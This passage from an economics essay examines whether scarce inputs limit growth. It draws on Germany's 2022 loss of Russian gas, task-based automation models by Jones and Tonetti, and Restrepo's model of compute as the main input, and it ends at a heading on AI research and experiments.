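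Bachmann and colleagues guarded against this by checking whether the implied rise in gas's share of spending was believable. Any model that predicts a huge loss from a shortage of a small input also predicts a huge rise in that input's share of spending. The 11% loss in the table would require gas to take about 90% of national income. They assumed instead that a 30% cut in gas would quadruple its share, from 1.2% to 4.8%, which gives a loss of about 1%. The largest loss in any of their calculations was 2.3%. They rounded it up to 3% because their model left out the risk that households facing high energy bills would spend less on other things, causing job losses.

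Critics expected far more damage. Germany's central bank estimated a loss of 5.1% of GDP, and a union-financed institute estimated 6%. The economist Tom Krebs, in work that the trade union federation paid for, considered scenarios with losses as high as 12%, and a study commissioned by a business association put the loss at 12.7%. The pessimists argued that factories could hardly replace gas at short notice and that each stoppage would spread along the supply chain. For example, a gas shortage would stop glass furnaces, leaving drug makers without bottles and hospitals without medicines.

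This view may hold for a single furnace but not for a whole economy. When one plant stops, its customers can buy from another plant, import the product or use a substitute, so the elasticity of substitution is usually higher for the whole economy than for any one production process. In March 2022, for example, the chief executive of the chemical company BASF warned that losing Russian gas could destroy Germany's prosperity. BASF later cut production of ammonia, which takes a great deal of gas, at its main German site and imported ammonia from plants abroad.

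### What happened

Germany kept buying Russian gas, but Russia began to reduce deliveries through its main pipeline in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Moll and colleagues compared the months from July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months of 2019 to 2021. The lost Russian gas equalled 41% of earlier consumption. Extra imports from other countries equalled 33%, and consumption fell by 20%. Together these more than covered the loss, leaving gas to refill storage. Industry used 26% less gas and households 17% less, while power stations used almost as much as before.

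Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, glass and paper dropped by nearly 20%. Output in other industries declined only slightly, which suggests that the shortage did not spread far along supply chains. GDP grew by 1.9% in 2022, although it fell by 0.4% in the last quarter, and then stayed roughly flat for the first three quarters of 2023.

These figures rule out a loss anywhere near 12%, since a loss that large would mean the economy had been on course to grow by about 12% without the cut. They are much less useful for distinguishing a loss of 1% from one of 3%, because the forecasts compared Germany with a Germany that still had Russian gas, and nobody can observe how fast that economy would have grown.

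The price of gas provides a second test. Spending on gas rose from about 1% of national spending to about 4% at its peak, close to what Bachmann and colleagues had assumed. In the simple CES function, a fourfold rise in that share after a 20% cut in gas implies a σ of about 0.14 and an output loss of about 0.5%. This estimate of σ is rough because many customers were still paying prices from older contracts. It is higher than the American estimates for energy as a whole, which makes sense because firms can partly replace gas with oil, coal or imported goods.

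### How much was substitution?

Two of the retrospective's three authors had also written the original forecast, so they were judging their own work. Sceptics reply that Germany got through the winter thanks to imports, subsidies, mild weather and the sacrifice of its heavy industry.

The strongest part of this reply concerns imports. They made up for more of the lost Russian gas than lower consumption did, so German factories never had to cope with the full loss. In a published comment on Moll and colleagues, the economist James Hamilton called this the most important reason for the mild outcome. Germany had been passing much of its imported gas on to its neighbours. When deliveries fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, it also cut its exports, so its net imports fell by only about 2 billion.

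Bachmann and colleagues had counted on some trade, so this does not contradict their argument, but it limits what the case can show about a worldwide shortage. Europe got its extra LNG largely by outbidding other buyers, and Asian imports fell, although weak Chinese demand may explain part of that. Gas can be a soft bottleneck for a rich country even when world supply is almost fixed, just as one AI company can buy chips that another then has to do without.

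Lead times also mattered. Germany could use existing pipelines and terminals in the Netherlands, Belgium and France, but its own first LNG terminal did not open until December 2022, almost ten months after the invasion. That winter, the new German terminals supplied gas equal to only about 3% of earlier consumption.

Subsidies shifted much of the cost from households and firms to taxpayers and probably supported consumer spending, but their design kept the incentive to save gas. If the price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would see its bill rise from €500 to €2,500. The German scheme would give it a fixed credit of €1,040, based on 80% of its past use, so it would still save 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it did not burn. A price cap of 12 cents would have cut that saving by more than half.

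Moll and colleagues calculate that temperatures accounted for only 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours of gas that Germany saved in 2022, or about 13%. The following winter was on average slightly colder than the four before it. Germany was also unlucky that repairs to French nuclear reactors and a drought that reduced hydropower kept demand for gas-fired power high in Europe.

Some of the gas saving came from lost production in heavy industry. Energy-intensive industries make up about 16% of German industrial output, and manufacturing is about a quarter of the economy. A 20% drop in those industries comes to roughly 0.8% of GDP, within the range that Bachmann and colleagues predicted. If the plants never reopen, the loss will continue after the shortage ends.

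GDP also misses part of the burden, because paying more for imported fuel makes a country's people poorer even if its factories produce as much as before. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since 1950, though gas was only one of the causes. Moll and colleagues accept that the biggest gap in their analysis was probably leaving out the effect of high bills on consumer spending. Hamilton goes further, arguing that the simple function rules out a recession by assumption because it keeps all workers and machines employed.

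Critics' forecasts were mainly about an embargo in spring 2022, but the actual cut came months later. Germany bought about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas between April and August, and still had about 160 in storage when the following winter ended. With the same consumption and the same supplies from elsewhere, an April cut-off would have raised prices, but Germany would still have ended the winter with its storage about a quarter full.

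Even on a generous reading, the German case is evidence only about losing a modest part of one input. When an input accounts for a small share of spending, such a loss does little damage, but a fixed supply of that input can still severely limit growth. With gas at 1% of income and σ at 0.05, losing a fifth of the gas costs 2.7% of output. Yet if the gas supply stayed fixed while all other inputs grew without limit, output could never rise by more than 27%. With σ at 0.14, it could at most roughly double. To grow much beyond that, the economy would have to find more gas or learn to do without it, as American firms began to do with oil after 1973.

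## Human work that machines cannot yet do

Gas accounted for only about 1% of German spending, but a fixed supply of it would still have capped growth. Human work accounts for about two-thirds of American income, and the workforce grows slowly no matter how much the economy spends. Tasks that only people can do could therefore hold back an economy full of AI systems far more than fuel does.

### A chain of tasks

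Task-based growth models divide production into many tasks, such as tilling a field, welding a car body or negotiating a contract. A CES function with σ below 1 combines the tasks into output, so doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing enough of another. Within a task, however, machines can fully replace people, and firms use whichever costs less. Automation is the switch from people to machines in one task after another.

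The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links." The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

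Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth, however good the economy becomes at everything else. They built on William Baumol's "cost disease", in which spending shifts toward whatever improves slowly, so further progress elsewhere adds less and less to output.

In one model, people and machines never get better at any task, and growth comes only from automating more tasks. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth settles at a steady rate. Workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, but they keep a large share of income because the rest of production depends on their work. But growth can explode if AI takes over all the tasks in producing both goods and ideas.

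The history of computers supports the assumption that σ is below 1. The share of American business income paid for information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late-1990s dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0% even as computing power multiplied and computers took on more tasks. If σ were above 1, the share should have grown. The data were published in 2024, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI chips.

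### What free software would add

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) ask how much richer the country would be if AI did everything that software now does, in unlimited amounts and at no cost. If the other 98% of the economy stayed fixed, the earlier ceiling formula would apply. With a σ of 0.5, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. In his talks, Jones presents this result as a rule that an unlimited amount of a task raises GDP by the task's share of GDP, but the rule holds only for small shares and a σ of about 0.5.

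The table applies the formula to larger parts of the economy. Each entry is output as a multiple of its starting level.

| Automated tasks' share of income | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One-half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, earns half of all wages and therefore a third of GDP. With their σ of 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from the journal version of Jones's article, in which AI replaces half of the economy's inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that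 result when σ is 0.2.

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on the corrected average from Gechert and colleagues. That average measures how easily an economy replaces labour with capital, partly by automating tasks. Replacing one task with another should be harder, so they treat the capital-labour figure as an upper limit. But they also cite capital-labour estimates from 0.4 to 0.7, so σ between tasks could be 0.5. In that case, free cognitive work would raise output by 50%.

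The software example also includes only the tasks that software already does. Optimists about AI expect cheap software to take over work that people do now, which would make the relevant share much larger than 2%. The example is good evidence against an explosion in growth from better software alone, but weak evidence about the effects of AI that can do most jobs.

### Where displaced workers go

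In these calculations, people add nothing more to output once AI takes over their work. If they moved to tasks that machines cannot do, they would ease the bottleneck. *GATE* lets users assume either that displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they leave the workforce for good. Epoch AI left out the cases in between because workers would then have to choose tasks by weighing what they can produce now against how soon AI will take over.

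The difference is large even in a simple example. Suppose that cognitive work, physical work and capital each earn a third of income, σ is 0.3, and AI makes cognitive work free and unlimited. Suppose too that former accountants are as good at physical work as the people already doing it. With output and total wages both starting at 100, the results are:

| Displaced workers | Other capital | Output | Total wages |
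|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the workforce | Unchanged | 119 | 89 |
| Move to physical work | Unchanged | 148 | 37 |
| Move to physical work | Doubles | 238 | 178 |

Reallocation more than doubles the gain in output, even with no new machinery. It also makes wages collapse, because twice as many people share the same tools and vehicles, and the owners of that capital collect 83% of income. Once capital has doubled too, both output and wages are far above where they started. More capital can be built, so an economy that can build quickly would spend less time in the situation shown in the middle row.

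The two extremes diverge further as automation proceeds. Suppose people at first do every task, σ is 0.3, and machines can do any automated task in practically unlimited amounts. When half the tasks are automated, output is 2.7 times its starting level if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and 1.3 times if they leave. At 90% automation the multiples are 27 and 2.7, and at 99% they are 720 and 7.2. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2.9% a year with free movement and 0.9% without it. The gap closes only when machines can do every task, because output then no longer depends on workers.

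When some of a job's tasks are automated, workers can shift their time to the others. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that radiologists do much besides reading scans. Automating three-quarters of a job can raise its pay, because the worker has more time for the remaining quarter. Automating the whole job lowers its pay, which is why he expects Uber drivers to lose from self-driving cars.

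### Automation's part in past growth

Jones and Tonetti divided past American productivity growth into two parts to learn how fast machines have relieved the human bottleneck. The first is the growth that would have happened if machines had improved no faster than people. The second is how much faster machines improved than people, multiplied by capital's share of income.

Productivity in private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Over the same period, effective labour per worker, which Jones and Tonetti infer from output per worker and labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. They estimate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks raises effective labour by 1/(1 − σ) times that rate, or about 2.4% a year when σ is 0.3. Automation therefore accounts for slightly more than all the growth in effective labour,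 leaving at most −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity. Capital earned 35% of income on average, so to produce productivity growth of 1.2%, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

Switching a task from a person to a machine adds nothing by itself in this model, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the person would not have. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Machines would still have improved, but capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% to almost nothing, so their improvement would have added little to productivity growth.

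That percentage depends on the starting year, because an earlier freeze gives losses more time to build up. If the freeze starts in 1987, the loss is at least 57% in car manufacturing, 50% in retail and 20% in the computer industry. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

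The automation rate is the least reliable number in the calculation. Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far each was automated at different dates, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half the estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and other sources could explain 1.1 of the 1.2 points of productivity growth. Automation might still have caused most of the growth, but the accounting would no longer prove it.

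Other research supports the broader idea that uneven progress slows economic growth. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson, in *Bottlenecks* (2023), found that productivity in American industries grew more slowly when their suppliers improved at very uneven rates. They argue that innovations in one industry often need matching innovations in others, just as better software does little for an electric car whose battery has not improved. They estimate that American manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if progress had been as evenly spread among industries as it was between 1977 and 1987. Aum and colleagues, in *Computerizing Industries and Routinizing Jobs*, found that when occupations and industries complement one another, those with the fastest productivity growth also shrink relative to the rest, so their progress adds less to overall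 productivity growth.

Neither result depends on asking an AI system how many tasks machines do. But both describe differences among industries or occupations that employ people throughout, so they can't show how long any particular human task will remain unautomated.

### Two scenarios for the coming decades

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. In their model, people spend part of output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines much faster than they improve people. As machines get better and wages rise, firms automate more tasks. Output then grows faster, which funds more research. The simulation starts from estimates that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Workers move freely among the remaining tasks, as in the more favourable of *GATE*'s two cases.

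In one scenario, AI is a continuation of past automation. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The table gives the results from the March 2026 version of the paper.

| | AI continues the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
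| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, near 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | About 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

In the faster scenario, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. No real economy could reach infinite income, so some limit that the model omits, such as energy or land, would have become the bottleneck by then.

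The projections have changed with each version. Income in 2060 was 19% above trend in the January draft's main projection, compared with 13% in March. Jones showed slightly faster growth in a talk in May, with income 15% above trend in the slow scenario and the three growth rates in the fast scenario rising to 4.7%, 7.3% and 13%. These revisions are small compared with the difference between the scenarios, which comes from how fast machines improve.

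Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last human tasks. In one case machines eventually do everything, in another people keep 3% of tasks forever, and in a third machines come ever closer to doing everything without getting there. If 3% remain, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their tasks. Human work is a hard bottleneck in that case, and a soft one if machines eventually do everything. In the slow scenario, growth looks the same in all three cases for 75 years, so during that time economists could not tell from growth statistics which kind of bottleneck the economy faces.

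Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the loop from output to ideas, automation and back to output. Jones and Tonetti measure it with a number they call Φ. If automation keeps approaching completion, growth settles at a steady rate when Φ is below 1 and accelerates without limit when it is above 1. Approximately,

Φ ≈ (ψ + x/(1 − σ))/g,

where ψ is the yearly improvement in people's work, x is the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year and g is the initial growth of total output. With ψ at 0.5%, x at 1.7%, σ at 0.3 and g at 3%, Φ is just under 1. With x at 4%, as in the computer industry, it is about 2.

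The slow scenario is therefore close to the threshold. The full model puts Φ at 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually reach 19% a year but would still be only 2.5% in 2075. In the approximate formula, lowering the automation rate from 1.7% to 1.5% would reduce the eventual growth rate to about 7%, while raising it to 2% would push Φ above 1. Estimates of x are far too imprecise to tell these cases apart. The slow start is a more robust result than the eventual growth rate, because it mostly reflects how few tasks machines take over each year.

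### Could automation go faster?

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts the weak-link argument but expects the weak links to disappear much sooner. He predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. He thinks AI systems that learn general skills broke the old trend about a decade ago, and that the data Jones and Tonetti use, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show the break. He expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade. The remaining bottlenecks would then be things like energy, and σ between human tasks would no longer matter.

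Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81% of tasks in 2023. To cut the remaining 19% to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the tasks still done by people each year. That is roughly eight times the computer industry's past rate of automation and twenty times that of private business as a whole.

McCluskey's main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, and similar trends on other tests. These tests mostly measure cognitive work, whereas the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and calming a patient with dementia at night. McCluskey argues that the trend will extend to physical work because robots now mainly lack ordinary hardware engineering, data and computing power. Jones replies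 that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after robot cars completed a desert race in 2005. One slow technology does not establish a general rule, particularly if AI speeds up the engineering, but it does show how long the last few difficulties can take.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, focuses on the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model, in which a single stock of ideas improves machines across all tasks. Real companies would have a strong incentive to direct research at the tasks holding them back, much as American firms put more effort into saving energy after oil became expensive. The higher the wages in the last human tasks, the more a firm could earn by automating them. Leaving out this incentive is a serious flaw, and it suggests that the model underestimates how quickly weak links would be automated. But the energy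 savings took decades, and for some tasks researchers may not know where to begin.

Coey also notes that the model has no separate category of AI research, so it cannot represent AI systems improving their own successors. If AI makes research itself more productive, parameters estimated from the past would no longer apply. He suggests adding "digital workers", a form of labour that companies could expand by investing in it. This would remove the slow growth of the workforce as a constraint on tasks AI can already do, but it would not help with tasks AI cannot do, where a digital worker produces nothing. The effect of the proposal therefore depends on McCluskey's question of how soon AI can do nearly everything.

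His point about joint production does not depend on full automation. Jones and Tonetti assume that a better computer never makes a person better at a human task. If an electrician with an AI assistant finds faults twice as fast, people are improving at their own tasks, perhaps by much more than the assumed 0.5% a year. That would matter most if some tasks are never automated, because long-run growth would then equal the rate at which people improve. If that rate rose from 0.5% to 3% a year, long-run growth would too.

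### A long surge and a changing σ

Even if some jobs always need people and this puts a ceiling on output, the economy could grow very fast for decades before reaching it. Suppose machines take over 95% of the tasks people do today and the displaced workers all move to the other 5%. With σ at 0.3, effective labour rises by a factor of 20^(1/0.7), or about 72, and output can rise by at least as much if there is enough machinery. If this took thirty years, growth would average about 15% a year before slowing to the pace of human improvement. If the displaced workers left the workforce instead, effective labour would rise only 3.6-fold, or about 4.4% a year over the same period.

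All these results use one σ for every pair of tasks, in every industry and at every stage of automation. Jones and Tonetti test other values, but they change σ everywhere at once. In the software industry, the minimum loss from freezing automation in 1987 is 25% of productivity growth with σ at 0.1, 50% at 0.3 and 95% at 0.5. There is no direct evidence on which value suits software. σ may also be higher for services that people can easily replace with automated ones, such as private lessons with an AI tutor, than for the wiring in a house, which nothing replaces.

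Even in one industry, σ between people and machines can fall sharply as automation proceeds. Suppose each unit of output takes nine hours of work that a machine could do equally well and one hour that only a person can do. At first, an hour of machine work replaces an hour of human work, so estimates of σ would be very high. As machines take over the nine hours, workers move to the remaining task and output rises up to tenfold. After that, all the workers are doing the task machines cannot do, so another machine adds nothing and σ is zero, which data from the early years of automation would not show.

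## Computing power as the main input to production

In these models, the last human tasks limit output because machines cannot do them at any price. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo instead assumes that computing power (compute) will eventually be able to do all valuable work, though some kinds will take far more of it than others. This is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Growth then depends on how fast the supply of compute grows.

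### Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck

In the model, the completed amount of any kind of work ω is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω),

where L(ω) is human labour, Q(ω) is the compute devoted to that work, and α(ω) is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. Bookkeeping might have a low α and surgery a high one. A production function F combines all kinds of work into output, with constant returns to scale. The total supply of compute, Q, is finite at any moment, so using it for one task means giving up something else. For physical work, Restrepo treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy and assumes that computers can control the necessary machinery.

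Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. In symbols, ω₀ is a bottleneck if, on every path where F(X) is unbounded,

X(ω₀) is unbounded or F_ω₀(X) is unbounded,

where F_ω₀ is the output that one more unit of ω₀ would add. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit on at least one path where both quantities stay bounded. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics and science as possible bottlenecks, and hospitality, crafts and customer support as possible supplementary work.

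This definition covers much more than hard bottlenecks. In a CES function, the marginal product F_ω₀ is proportional to (Y/X(ω₀))^(1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If the amount of ω₀ stays fixed while output grows, its marginal product rises without limit for any finite σ. The work therefore counts as a bottleneck even when σ is 2, although output could then grow forever without more of ω₀. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025), a July draft of the chapter, added that a bottleneck's price would capture "an expanding share of output", which is true only when σ is below 1. The October version omits the phrase.

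Work is supplementary only if the value of an extra unit levels off as the economy grows. One function with this property is Y = X₁ + X₁·X₂/(X₁ + X₂), where X₂ might be live music and X₁ everything else. Another unit of live music never adds more than one unit of output, however rich the economy becomes.

The word "bottleneck" caused confusion when Restrepo presented the work. In the podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin say that people at the conference wanted a different name because they associated the word with small steps in a process that AI can't complete alone. Lichtenberg (2026) added another misunderstanding in the press article *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* by presenting the survival of most human work as Restrepo's conclusion. Restrepo wrote only that much of today's work "may never be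 automated", and in an ordinary CES economy no work is supplementary.

### Why compute reaches every bottleneck

Restrepo proves that compute eventually does at least part of every bottleneck task. Output must grow without limit, because the economy could always split its compute evenly among all tasks, which would yield output at least proportional to Q. If people alone did some bottleneck task forever, the limited number of workers would limit the amount of this work, so by the definition of a bottleneck, the value of an extra unit would rise without limit.

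The value of compute in its other uses does not rise, because each additional unit goes to a slightly less valuable purpose. Eventually, an extra unit of the human task is worth more than α(ω) units of compute used elsewhere, and firms start to automate the task.

AI can make both bread and wine without contradicting David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, even if AI has a comparative advantage in bread and people have one in wine. If AI made only bread and people made only wine, bread production would grow with compute while wine production stayed fixed, so moving some compute to wine would raise the value of output. Ricardo's example requires only one of the two trading partners to specialise.

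Once compute contributes to every task, a worker who does task ω frees α(ω) units of compute for other uses. Human labour therefore counts as extra compute. If all work is a bottleneck, constant returns make output proportional to the total:

Y = A·(Q + Σ CEU(s)·H(s)).

Here A is the output from one unit of compute, and H(s) is the number of workers with skill s. CEU(s), or compute-equivalent units, is the highest α among the tasks those workers can do, because they save the most compute on that task. Each worker earns A·CEU(s), the value of the compute that would replace them. This wage stays constant as Q grows, so labour's share of income falls toward zero. Workers who do supplementary tasks that firms have not automated earn less than A·CEU(s), because firms would use compute instead if the wage were higher.

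### Two tasks and a hundred workers

Suppose that 100 workers can each do either paperwork or plumbing, and that output is Cobb-Douglas, Y = √(X₁·X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of paperwork and plumbing done. Replacing a worker takes 1 unit of compute in paperwork and 10 in plumbing. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if compute could never do plumbing.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour's share | Output if only people can do plumbing | Total wages in that case |
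|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 158 | 50% | 316 | 158 |
| 10,000 | 1,739 | 158 | 9% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 15,970 | 158 | 1% | 3,162 | 1,581 |

As compute grows to 100 units, it takes over the paperwork and the workers become plumbers. Their wages then triple, because plumbing becomes more valuable as paperwork becomes abundant. At 1,000 units, a plumber earns as much as 10 units of compute, and firms begin to automate plumbing. From then on, each unit of compute adds 0.158 to output and each worker adds 1.58, however much compute there is.

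Workers earn more in the long run if plumbing is never automated, even though the economy is smaller. Restrepo's transition results follow the same logic. Wages change gradually when firms know how to automate a task but must wait for enough compute, whereas they can drop suddenly when compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for the technology. If engineers learned to automate plumbing only after compute had reached 10,000 units, output would jump by 74% and wages would fall by 68%.

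### Whether workers gain

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to. If they were adding less than that to the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. No such gain remains in an efficient economy, so their wages must be at least as high as before.

In *Discussion*, a published comment, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers much less certain. The proof compares an economy with AGI to one with no compute, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Completing the automation could lower wages, as the sudden automation of plumbing does in the example. They also cite historical evidence that wages fall when automation takes over workers' most expert tasks.

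Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if other inputs are scarce. People in the AI-free zone would need land, materials and energy, and AI companies might outbid them. Restrepo replies that the combined income of workers and the owners of those other inputs would still rise, and that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. But combined income could rise while wages fall, leaving workers who own no land worse off. Thompson and colleagues add that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth itself, unless AI can replace them as well as labour.

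### Where the compute comes from

Restrepo's result assumes that α, the compute needed to do a task, reaches a finite value for every task, and that Q, the total supply of compute, grows without limit. Compute therefore removes the human bottleneck in the model, but its own supply is assumed, not explained.

Restrepo's case for the second premise is mainly historical. World computing capacity grew from about 10^15 operations per second in 1980 to 10^18 in 2007 and roughly 10^21 by a 2023 estimate, and the long-run limit may be as high as 10^54. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, so eight billion brains perform about 10^26 to 10^28 in total. If that is the computing power needed to replace people, capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold from the 2023 estimate just to bring labour's share down to half in Restrepo's formula. Lichtenberg mistakenly gives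 10^18 as the total for all human brains, which would mean that computers had matched humanity by 2007.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that the historical trend will continue by itself. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although AI chips have kept improving for longer. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. If both kinds of progress slow, extra computing power will cost proportionally more, and its supply could level off before automation is complete.

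The second premise looks less secure once the economy has to pay for its compute. Suppose people in the two-task example spend 30% of output on new compute, and a fifth of the stock wears out each year. If a unit of output buys six units of compute, the stock eventually grows by about 8.5% a year. If it buys only three, compute is still reproducible but too expensive to sustain growth, so the stock levels off at about 2,500 units and workers keep 29% of income.

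*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) includes this cost in its model. Producing compute uses up goods that people could otherwise consume, and each additional unit costs more than the last. Heavy use of AI therefore raises the price of compute, which makes firms automate fewer tasks. *GATE* also connects Restrepo's two premises. The compute used to train AI systems determines which tasks they can do, and the compute used to run them determines how many "digital workers" they supply, so a shortage of either can delay automation.

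Restrepo's conclusion that growth need not explode also depends on a given supply of compute. In an extension, AI does all scientific work too, and output grows at

g_Q·(1 + 1/β),

where g_Q is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, output grows by 30% a year. But g_Q stays at 20% however rich or technologically advanced the economy becomes. If people spent a constant share of output on compute, better technology would speed up the growth of compute, which would speed up technology in turn, and growth would keep accelerating.

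*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a related feedback that produces explosive growth, in which output is invested in more capital and production generates data that improve AI. As in Restrepo's model, wages stagnate in the long run if automation becomes complete. Without capital accumulation, the last tasks take a very long time to automate, because the share of tasks that people do declines as a power of time. If that share fell in proportion to 1/t and reached 10% in year 10, it would not reach 1% until year 100.

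### Tasks that compute may never do

The first premise can also be challenged. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could replace athletes, because people watch sport for the human struggle. They do not think this would stop growth, which requires only that AI can do enough tasks for output to expand without the rest. In conference slides for *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo similarly argues that work with mainly cultural value is unlikely to be a bottleneck, and that even if it were, only a select few people would have growing wages.

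Checking AI's work is a more serious candidate for a bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification is the true bottleneck, because AI systems working without enough oversight could produce output that only appears valuable. This would undermine Restrepo's result unless AI systems can eventually check one another reliably, in which case verification is just another task with a high α.

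*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) examines physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that moving and handling objects, which people do with little effort, is harder for computers than logic or mathematics. In Bara's numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as an hour of cognitive work. Both kinds of work have an exponent of 0.5 in a Cobb-Douglas function, and compute grows by about 22% a year.

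Compute fully replaces workers in the cognitive task after about 11.5 years but doesn't begin to replace them in the physical one until about year 92. During the eighty years in between, workers receive half of income, and output grows by about 10.5% a year, less than half as fast as compute. Bara's table lists labour's share of income as zero by year 100, but the model's equations give 17%. The dates mean little, because the example has only about half a million full-time workers and uses a per-second estimate of the world's AI computing capacity as a yearly total.

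Bara then separates two cases. In the first, compute grows without limit but cannot do some essential physical task at all, so α is infinite. Labour's share then settles at the exponent on physical work, which is 50% in the example. Bara's abstract attributes this result to finite compute, but the theorem assumes that compute grows without limit.

Labour's constant share also depends on the Cobb-Douglas form, in which σ is 1. If σ is 0.5 and only people can do plumbing, output in the two-task economy can never exceed 200, four times its starting level, and labour's share approaches 100%. If σ is 2, output and wages keep growing, but labour's share falls toward zero.

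In Bara's other case, the supply of compute approaches a maximum, which preserves some labour income even when AI can do every task. People keep doing a physical task if replacing them all would take more compute than the economy will ever have. If compute in the two-task economy stops growing at 500 units, people do all the plumbing and receive half of income. If it stops at 10,000 units, compute does some of both tasks, but workers still receive 9% of income.

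| | Unlimited compute, AI can do every task | Unlimited compute, only people can do one essential task | Limited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does compute reach every bottleneck? | Yes | No | Only if the limit is high enough |
| Long-run output | Grows as fast as compute | Reaches a ceiling if σ is below 1; otherwise keeps growing | Levels off |
| Long-run wages | Level off | Level off if σ is below 1; otherwise keep growing for people who can do the task | Level off |
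| Labour's share of income | Falls to zero | Approaches 100% if σ is below 1, stays constant at 1, and falls to zero above 1 | Stays above zero |

Restrepo's cap on wages still applies in all three columns to workers whose tasks AI can do at a finite cost, since no firm would pay them more than the price of the compute that could replace them. That price, and therefore the cap, stays higher when compute is limited.

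## Computing power in AI research

Companies can also get more work out of the chips they already have by improving the algorithms that run on them, and AI systems now help with this research. If AI did all of it, each improvement would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who could then find the next improvement sooner. Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating in this way without additional hardware. Whether that can happen depends on how much faster AI can improve when research labour is practically unlimited but compute is fixed.

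### Why research needs experiments

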